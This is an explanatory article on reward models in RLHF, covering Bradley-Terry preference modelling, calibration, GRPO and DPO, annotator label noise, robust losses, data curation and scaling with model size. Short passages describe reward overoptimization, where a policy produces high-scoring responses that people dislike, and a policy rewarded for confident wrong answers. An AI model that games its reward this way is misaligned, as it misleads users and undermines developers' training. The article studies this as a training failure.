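# Reward model size and noise in training from human preferences

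## How human comparisons become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and developers usually then train it on examples of good answers. For most of what people ask a chatbot, nobody can write a formula that measures how good an answer is, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. In RLHF, developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which estimates how much people would like a given response. The language model, which researchers call the policy, then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

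People don't score any outputs in that last stage, so the reward model's errors about people's preferences enter the policy's training. Many researchers have studied how a reward model's size and design affect those errors, and which errors do harm.

### One prompt and two responses

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an early assistant. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models. At each turn the interface showed two responses, and the worker chose the more helpful and honest one. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted every other comparison as a win for the chosen response, regardless of the preference's strength.

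In one pair from an evaluation set in the same work, a user asks for help understanding how the US presidential election works. In response A, the assistant apologises, admits that it does not know and suggests Google. Response B explains the Electoral College fluently but gets numbers wrong, including the total number of electors, which it gives as 270. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 to win. Anthropic's researchers, who wrote the pair, marked A as better because B is misleading.

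Suppose a crowdworker agrees and picks A. The dataset gains one record with the prompt, A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. The researchers then fit a reward model to these records. Their base dataset held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness. The reward model takes the prompt and a single response and outputs a number, and training raises the chosen response's number relative to the rejected one's. In the final stage, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their dataset for this stage and another 369,000 that a language model had written.

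Their reward models failed on the election pair, scoring B far above A. They suspect this happened because the training data contained only responses written by models, whereas people had written this pair. A policy trained against such a score is rewarded for writing confident answers with wrong numbers.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models are language models with a small change at the end. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, removed the layer that turns the model's internal state into a choice of next token and trained the model to output one number instead. A model of this kind is a scalar reward model. (Others write their judgement as text: in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a language model reasons and drafts a report before it assigns a score.)

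To learn from choices, a scalar reward model needs an assumption about how its numbers relate to what people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that a person prefers A to B at $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rewrites each strength as $e^{r}$, where the reward $r$ can be any number, and then divides top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$:

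$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a reward model scores B at 1.5 and A at 0.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted share of people who prefer B is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 1/1.368$, or 73%. The predicted share is 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3.

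Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice this means minimizing the average, over all comparisons, of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the worker picks B and 1.31 if the worker picks A. The slope of the loss is also steeper for A (0.73 against 0.27), so a choice that contradicts the current scores changes them almost three times as much as one that confirms them. This helps training correct wrong scores, but it also means that a mistaken label on an easy pair pushes the scores especially far in the wrong direction.

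These formulas use only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the prediction nor the loss, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against treating a score as the probability that a response is correct. The InstructGPT researchers set the zero point by shifting all scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the added constant can also differ between prompts. A reward model could add one constant to every response about elections and another to every poem without changing the loss, so a poem that scores 2 is not necessarily a better answer than an explanation that scores 1.

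The model rests on a strong assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists limits including that the model does not allow for ties and cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The model also reduces every quality of a response to a single number. If one response is honest but useless and another looks useful but is wrong, their scores depend on how much each of those qualities counts.

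### Ranking accuracy and calibration

The usual test of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that it orders as the reference labels do. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write it for a prompt $x$ and pairs of responses $y, y'$ as

$$\text{acc} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

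where $r_G$ is the reward that would reflect what people actually want, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two signs match. Since nobody can observe $r_G$, benchmarks use human or AI labels in its place. The size of the gap plays no part in the measure. A reward model that puts the better response ahead by 0.01 gets the same credit as one that puts it ahead by 5.

Calibration concerns the size of the gap. A reward model is well calibrated if, for example, people pick the favoured response in 73% of the pairs where it predicts a 73% preference. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Calibrated Preference Learning* with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins, take the difference between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and average those differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

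As a hypothetical example, two reward models score the same 100 human-labeled pairs. Model X separates every pair by a gap of 1 and orders 73 of them as people did. A gap of 1 predicts 73% agreement, so X's calibration error is zero. Model Y separates every pair by a gap of 4 and orders 80 correctly. A gap of 4 predicts 98% agreement, so Y's calibration error is 0.18. Y is more accurate than X but much worse calibrated. Dividing all of Y's scores by 2.9 would almost entirely correct its calibration without changing the order of any pair.

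Real reward models show a looser version of the same pattern. Thies and colleagues examined models from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the best of four responses, and found that calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with the overall benchmark score. The link was weakest for mathematics and for precise instructions, where a small slip can make a whole response wrong. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and that those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. But the models were less accurate when comparing better responses. A late reward model reached 74% accuracy on pairs from their earliest policies, 70% on pairs from policies that had already filtered their outputs through a reward model, and 67% on pairs from policies trained with RLHF.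 As training improves a policy's responses, the reward model therefore compares them less accurately.

### How the policy learns from the scores

The algorithms that raise the policy's reward mostly belong to a family called policy gradient methods. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights a little to make that response more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was bad. In Lambert's notation, adapted to whole responses, the change to the weights $\theta$ is

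$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. The multiplier $A$ is the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, an estimate of the policy's typical reward on this prompt.

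The baseline matters because Bradley-Terry rewards are defined only up to an added constant. If A scores 10 and B scores 11, an algorithm that multiplied by the raw reward would push up the probability of both responses, B's only slightly more. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 makes it push A down and B up. This does not bias training, provided the baseline does not depend on which response the policy wrote. Response probabilities add up to one, so equal pushes on every response cancel out on average. The baseline changes only how much the update varies from one batch of samples to the next.

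Older systems trained an additional large model, a critic, to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the critic and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

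Four responses with rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.37, which gives advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. If the rewards were ten times closer together (0.46, 0.48, 0.50 and 0.56), the advantages would be the same. Group normalization therefore removes differences of scale between reward models, but it also gives nearly equal responses large positive and negative advantages, whether or not the differences between them are meaningful. Lambert describes the extra weight on low-variation prompts as a bias of the method, and some variants don't divide by the standard deviation for that reason. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on how many responses the group contains and how much their rewards vary.

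The reward model is only reliable for responses somewhat like those it learned from, and a policy that drifts far enough can produce responses that score well but that people dislike, a problem called overoptimization. The traditional safeguard is the KL penalty, where the algorithm maximizes the reward minus $\lambda$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL distance. This distance is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy writes, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this training began. It is zero when the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy favours responses that its earlier version would rarely have written. A larger $\lambda$ holds the policy back more. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001, and since the distance typically stayed below 100, the penalty typically subtracted at most about a tenth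 of a reward point. They suspected that it was unnecessary. Lambert reports that many recent training runs for reasoning tasks omit the penalty.

### Best-of-n sampling and online DPO

A reward model can also improve responses without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Bai and colleagues mostly used $n = 16$ when they collected data this way. The method requires $n$ times as much computation for each answer. It depends only on which response scores highest, so Model Y's inflated scores would not matter here.

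Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses. Lambert derives its loss by solving for the policy that best trades reward against KL distance. In that solution, the reward of a response equals $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss makes the constant vanish and leaves

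$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

The original form of DPO needs no separate reward model, because it learns from a fixed set of human or AI comparisons. The compared responses often come from other models, or are ones the policy would no longer write. Online DPO replaces these comparisons with new ones. In the version from *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the current policy writes two responses at each training step and another language model picks the better one, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

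Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters instead. It scored several responses from the current policy, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected responses. They compared this method, online DPO, with GRPO using the same reward model and starting policy. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model judges responses against those of a reference system, the policy won 27% of comparisons before training, 53% after DPO on fixed data, 75% after GRPO and 83% after online DPO. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, GRPO scored higher with one judge and online DPO with another. Fresh responses from the current policy seem to have mattered more than the choice between the two algorithms, even though GRPO uses the sizes of the differences between rewards and online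 DPO uses only the order of the rewards.

### Label noise, estimate variance, sampling noise and reward variance

Papers on reward models use "noise" and "variance" for at least four things. The invented scores below, for the two election responses, illustrate all four. Both scalar reward models learned from the same comparisons in different random orders, and their scores are centred on zero. The generative reward model writes its score as text, so a second run on the same input can produce a different score.

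| Source of the judgement | Response A (admits ignorance) | Response B (fluent, wrong numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who prefer it, out of five | 3 | 2 |
| Scalar reward model 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scalar reward model 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Generative reward model, first run (out of 10) | 4 | 7 |
| Generative reward model, second run (out of 10) | 6 | 5 |

**Label noise** is error and disagreement in the comparisons, such as the three-to-two split here. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators work under time pressure and may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, which would explain the two votes for B. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

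**Estimate variance** is the difference between reward models trained in equivalent ways. Response A gets −0.5 from one scalar model and 0.1 from the other. The first predicts that 73% of people prefer B, and the second that 55% prefer A. Bai and colleagues also trained separate reward models on two halves of their data, then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores were close early in policy training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first.

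**Sampling noise** is the change in a generative reward model's verdict from one run to the next on identical input. For example, the score for response B might drop from 7 to 5 on a second run, which flips the verdict. A scalar reward model does not sample, so its score for a given input is always the same apart from tiny rounding effects.

**Reward variance** is the spread of the rewards that one reward model gives to the different responses a policy writes for a prompt. In the table, it is calculated across a row. If the policy writes A and B equally often, the reward variance is 0.25 under scalar model 1 and 0.01 under scalar model 2. Razin and colleagues show that it equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn responses, so it measures how far apart the reward model scores the responses the policy is likely to write. They also warn against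 confusing it with the variance of gradient estimates from batch to batch, which a baseline reduces.

Estimate variance and sampling noise are defects. Response A is equally good in every row, so the changes in its score carry no information about its quality. Label noise is mostly a defect too, but some of it records real differences in taste. If 60% of people prefer one response, a calibrated reward model should predict 60%. Averaging over more annotators, reward models or runs will reduce these errors, but it will not remove a mistake that every reward model shares, such as a bias toward fluent answers.

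Averaging away the reward variance would give every response to a prompt the same reward. Each reward would then equal the baseline, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that very low reward variance slows policy gradient training even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. But a reward model with high variance can still rank responses wrongly. On this prompt, scalar model 1 has 25 times the reward variance of scalar model 2 and gives the wrong response the highest reward.

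## Disagreement and error in preference labels

Label noise gets into the data before anyone trains a reward model. A label is noisy when it differs from the choice the developer wanted to record, so what counts as an error depends on whether the developer wanted, for example, the judgement of a careful expert or that of most users. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. Whether collecting more labels helps also depends on which type of variation is present.

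### Sources of label noise

Some labels are careless errors, made when an annotator misreads a response, gets tired or clicks the wrong button. If such mistakes are independent and happen less than half the time, the majority of a large number of labels will be right.

Other labels are close calls, where the two responses are about equally good and the same person might choose differently on another day. Collecting more labels for such a pair brings the split close to 50:50, which is correct because the two responses should get nearly equal rewards.

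People also have stable differences in taste, such as whether they prefer a two-line answer or one that includes the reasoning. Extra labels measure this split more precisely but don't remove it, and only for the people who do the labeling. When Bai and colleagues chose their regular crowdworkers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

Finally, many annotators favor the same surface features, which have little to do with quality. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers still often preferred responses containing links that did not work. Length is a well-known example. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found, in experiments on three datasets, that RLHF relies to a surprising extent on making responses longer. Collecting more labels from people with the same bias does not average it out and only makes the reward model more confident in it.

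### How often annotators agree

Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on 63% of about 320 test comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50%. Bai and colleagues also ran the reward model on these comparisons. It agreed most with the crowdworkers, whose choices it had been trained to predict, but the largest reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. These comparisons may have been unusually hard, since the reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

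The same person may also label the same comparison differently on different days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

An agreement rate differs from an error rate. If every pair has one right answer and two annotators each miss it independently with probability $e$, they are both right or both wrong, and so agree, with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$. For $e=0.2$ this is $0.64+0.04=0.68$. The retest result is what we would see if people had fixed preferences and recorded one in five wrongly. By the same formula, 63% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 25% for each group. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would be wrong 37% of the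 time.

These calculations treat all disagreement as error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on two datasets with repeated labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labels each, two from crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field (*ResponseRank*, 2025). HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of both responses in each pair from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues called a pair divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

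The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and noted likely causes, often several for one pair. They cited differences in length for 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting for 20% and 32%, ambiguous prompts for 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses for 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the annotators. When a pair differs in length, the vote may still have split because an annotator was careless.

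If much of the disagreement reflects taste, a reward model should give similar scores to two responses that annotators disagree about, but the models that Zhang and colleagues trained did not. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on aggregated ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when no annotator opposed the majority, and 1.34 points apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. Training on every individual label did not solve the problem.

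Language models are more consistent annotators than people. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs, and language models agreed with each other on more than 90%. The models' labels aren't necessarily more accurate, since models that share a bias toward long answers would also agree.

### What random flips do to a Bradley-Terry model

Suppose that a share $p$ of people truly prefer response A to response B, and that careless errors flip each label with probability $e$, whatever the responses contain. A label favours A if the annotator prefers A and records it correctly, or prefers B and records it wrongly. The observed share is therefore

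$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

For $p=0.9$ and $e=0.2$, this gives 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so a reward model that fits these labels perfectly learns a gap of 1.05 instead of 2.20. The table shows the effect of 20% flips for other values of $p$.

| True share preferring A | True reward gap | Share in the labels | Fitted reward gap |
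|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Label errors don't change the order of the responses as long as $e$ is below one half. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$, so the response that most people prefer still gets most of the labels. But the errors shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. When $e=0.2$, no fitted gap between two directly compared responses can exceed $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, would undo a uniform shrinkage but not this uneven one.

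Flipped labels also limit how well a reward model can score on a test set. If 20% of the labels are flipped, a judge that always picks the better response scores 80%. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are flipped, a judge that is right with probability $a$ scores $e+(1-2e)a$. With 20% flips, a measured accuracy of 70% corresponds to a true accuracy of 83%, and a true improvement of ten points raises measured accuracy by only six.

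Two annotators agree with each other less often than a perfect judge would agree with either of them. If each annotator independently mislabels 20% of pairs, they agree with each other on 68% of pairs, while the judge agrees with each of them on 80%. A reward model that pools many people's labels can therefore agree with an expert more often than a single crowdworker does, as in the comparison by Bai and colleagues.

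Random flips also increase the number of labels needed. A flip rate of $e$ multiplies the better response's lead by $1-2e$, and the number of labels needed to detect a lead grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. A flip rate of 20% requires about 2.8 times as many labels as clean data, 30% about 6 times, 40% about 25 times and 45% about 100 times.

### Errors that depend on the response

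These results assume the same flip rate for every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but lets the rate vary with the prompt and the two responses. The order may then not be preserved, because the rate can exceed one half on some pairs even if it is low on average.

In the earlier election question, response A admits ignorance and response B is fluent but wrong. Suppose that 90% of people would prefer A if they checked the numbers, but that B's fluent style flips 60% of the labels. Labellers then choose A only $0.6-0.2\times0.9=42\%$ of the time, and the fitted reward is higher for B. Collecting 1,000 more labels under the same conditions would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward gap.

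### Experiments that add label noise

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. As the derivation predicts, their predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, but they still ranked most pairs correctly. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labeled comparisons, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the original model was overconfident and the flipped labels made its predictions less extreme.

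Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant", but measuring the share of accuracy kept makes the loss look small. If a reward model's accuracy on clean labels is 70%, random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, would keep 71% of that accuracy. A model that kept 79% would be 55% accurate, only 5 percentage points better than guessing.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2 with labels on a seven-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Its average score on the benchmark RewardBench was 84% with the original labels. The score fell to 80% when they replaced a quarter of the labels with random points on the scale, 76% when they replaced half and 72% when they replaced three quarters. Only three of the seven points favour the wrong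 response, so replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of the preferences. The score was 85% when they instead shifted every label by one point at random, so errors in the strength of a preference did far less damage than random replacements, many of which reversed its direction.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran a similar test on the policy in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They took reference labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model, corrupted between 5% and 50% of them, and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter policy on the result. They then measured how often the trained policy's responses beat those of the starting model. Ten more points of noise reduced this win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved the policy at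 45% noise but made it worse at 50%. The steep drop at high noise rates fits the calculation above, in which a flip rate of 30% multiplies the number of labels needed by about 6 and a flip rate of 45% multiplies it by about 100.

Gao and colleagues also tried noise that falls mostly on close calls. At the same overall rate, it did about as much harm as random flips, which is somewhat surprising because a mistake between two nearly equal responses should matter less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested this kind of noise with training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They took gold rewards from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. In the largest set, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. In best-of-n sampling, the highest gold reward still grew roughly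 as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as it did with noiseless labels, but the fit was looser. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels need more comparisons to average out. Their test was favourable because the Bradley-Terry loss assumes exactly this kind of noise.

Label errors that depend on content are harder to handle. Xu and colleagues flipped labels in UltraFeedback according to a rule based on features such as response length, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the data with DPO. The reward implied by the policy ranked 68% of clean test pairs correctly without added flips, 59% at a flip rate of 20%, and 52% at 40%. The policy's win rate against the starting model changed less regularly, from 67% without added flips to 56% at 20% and 64% at 40%.

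### Losses that allow for noise

If a developer knows the flip rate, a different loss can correct for it. *Robust DPO*, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it, combines the loss for the recorded choice with the loss for the opposite choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{recorded}) - e\,\mathcal{L}(\text{opposite})}{1-2e}$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the true label. The recorded choice is the true one with probability $1-e$ and the opposite one with probability $e$. Weighting the two cases by these probabilities and adding them cancels the wrong choice's loss and leaves the true choice's loss with coefficient $\big((1-e)^2-e^2\big)/(1-2e)=1$. But the correction makes individual examples count for more. The weights on the recorded and opposite choices are 1.33 and −0.33 at $e=0.2$, and 5.5 and −4.5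 at $e=0.45$, so training becomes very sensitive to which labels are wrong as $e$ grows. At $e=0.5$ the labels carry no information, and the formula divides by zero.

A milder method, cDPO, mixes in some of the opposite label's loss instead of subtracting it. Training then stops widening a score gap once the predicted probability of the recorded choice reaches $1-e$. This prevents extreme scores but doesn't restore the gaps that noise has compressed.

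*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) takes an approach that works without knowing the flip rate. A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is always the same constant $C$, where $z$ is the reward gap. With random flips the expected loss is

$$(1-e)\,\ell(z)+e\,\ell(-z)=(1-2e)\,\ell(z)+eC$$

If every label has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below one half, the rewards that minimize a symmetric loss on the noisy labels also minimize it on clean labels. The Bradley-Terry loss is not symmetric. Symmetric losses have a drawback, which is that the rewards trained with them show which response is preferred but not by how much, so a developer cannot read the scores as preference probabilities.

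All three corrections assume that every pair has the same flip rate. Xu and colleagues tested robust DPO on labels whose flip rate depended on the responses, and its accuracy was 62% at 20% flips and 48% at 40%. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from the pair's features. Its accuracy was 70% and 71% at the same two levels. When FA-DPO estimates that a label is probably wrong, it can train toward the opposite choice.

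This is a large improvement, but the test favored FA-DPO. The artificial flips followed a rule based on features including length, and FA-DPO fits a rule of that kind, with length as an input. With real labels, the data don't show whether annotators chose long responses by mistake or because they liked them. Treating those choices as errors may correct a bias or remove a real preference.

### Filtering and relabeling the data

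Developers can also remove or change suspicious labels. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs on which their reference reward model predicted at least an 80% preference. This filter discarded more than half of the data but improved the policy when the noise fell mostly on close calls. It did not help against random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. They filtered with the same model that had defined the correct labels, whereas a developer would have to use a less reliable one.

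*RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on the noisy labels, then flipped every human label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's comparisons and 20% in a summarization dataset. DPO produced better policies on the corrected labels than on the original ones. The reward model had presumably averaged out enough careless errors that flipping fixed more labels than it made wrong. This method cannot find a bias that most annotators share, because the reward model learns that bias too.

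In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered and relabeled data on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and curated them in two stages. In the first, annotators checked labels under a detailed protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and could get help from language models, but they made the final decision themselves. Language models then labeled similar pairs, with the human-checked examples in their prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, found pairs like the ones it got wrong, and repeated the process eight times, which produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models checked the remaining pairs without human annotators. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

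Trained on these data, an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, at 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6%. Many of the discarded labels were therefore probably wrong, not just uncertain.

Liu and colleagues tested the effects of data quality and quantity on an early version of their dataset, which had 16 million pairs. Training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not improve on their initial reward model, but accuracy kept rising as they added curated pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on just 1.8% of this early version, about 290,000 pairs, beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

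How people checked the labels also mattered. In a test covering the first round of curation, the starting model scored 71.0. Human labels based only on the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4. Adding written notes on what a good answer needed gave 72.1, and the full protocol with search and other tools gave 74.2. In a related test, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points. Much of the gain from human work came from giving people the means to check a response. This probably helps most with errors like the one in the election example, and several of the benchmarks reward avoiding such errors. The result is weaker evidence about questions of taste, where there is nothing to look up.

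Better labels can also make up for a smaller model. The Skywork reward model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2%, slightly above the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. A fair test of the effect of size therefore requires training every model on the same labels.

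## How reward model size affects the prediction of human preferences

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a controlled test of reward model size, using summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons. They then measured how often each model picked the summary that people preferred in pairs it had not seen. Doubling the parameters raised this accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the comparisons raised it by about 1.1.

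The model with 6.7 billion parameters came close to the accuracy of a single human labeler. On summaries of news articles, which were not in its training data, it agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. A reward model could exceed that rate. If all of the labelers' disagreement came from independent mistakes, a judge that always picks the better summary would agree with them about 79% of the time.

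### Gains from parameters and from data

Two years later, Bai and colleagues measured the same thing for conversations with an assistant. They trained seven reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times larger than the last. Every model first learned from comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then made a single pass through the crowdworkers' choices. For the helpfulness data, held-out accuracy in percent roughly followed

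$$\text{accuracy} \approx 72 + 0.7\,\ln\frac{P}{100\text{ billion}} + 1.5\,\ln\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of comparisons and $\ln$ the natural logarithm. Bai and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm next to their formula, but elsewhere in the same work they write $\log 10/400 \approx 1/174$, which is only true for natural logarithms. Ten times the parameters therefore adds $0.7 \times 2.303 = 1.6$ percentage points, and twice the data adds $1.5 \times 0.693 = 1.0$ point.

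The table compares these gains with those for summaries. The tenfold figures for summaries assume that every doubling adds the same amount.

| Change | Gain for assistant conversations (points) | Gain for summaries (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the parameters | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Twice the comparisons | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Ten times the comparisons | 3.5 | 3.7 |

More data helped about equally in the two studies, but a larger model helped almost four times as much with summaries as with assistant conversations. For conversations, doubling the number of comparisons helped as much as making the model 4.4 times larger. In the fit, going from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, a factor of 4,000, adds only about 6 points.

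The trend did not hold when Bai and colleagues trained their models on the OpenAI summarization data. Accuracy changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and no simple formula fit the results. They suggest that this may be because a model with 6 billion parameters generated the summaries. A reward model much smaller than the one that generated the summaries may miss the differences between them. The OpenAI experiment covered almost the same range of sizes, so its average of 1.8 points per doubling may include a similar jump. If so, the average would be a poor guide to the effect of size above 13 billion parameters.

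The trend was also less regular when Bai and colleagues mixed the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The two datasets often conflict, since a refusal is usually a bad answer to an ordinary question but a good answer to a dangerous one. Reward models trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other. Larger models learned both more easily. When the researchers gave harmlessness examples ten times their normal weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the smallest model and only 1.5% for the largest.

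How much extra data helps also depends on the dataset and the model. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on subsets of their four datasets, without added noise, and the 7-billion-parameter models gained least from each doubling of the data. On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, a doubling added between 2.4% and 4.7% on average, well above the 1.0 point in the Bai fit. But these gains were measured on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset.

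### Calibration at high scores

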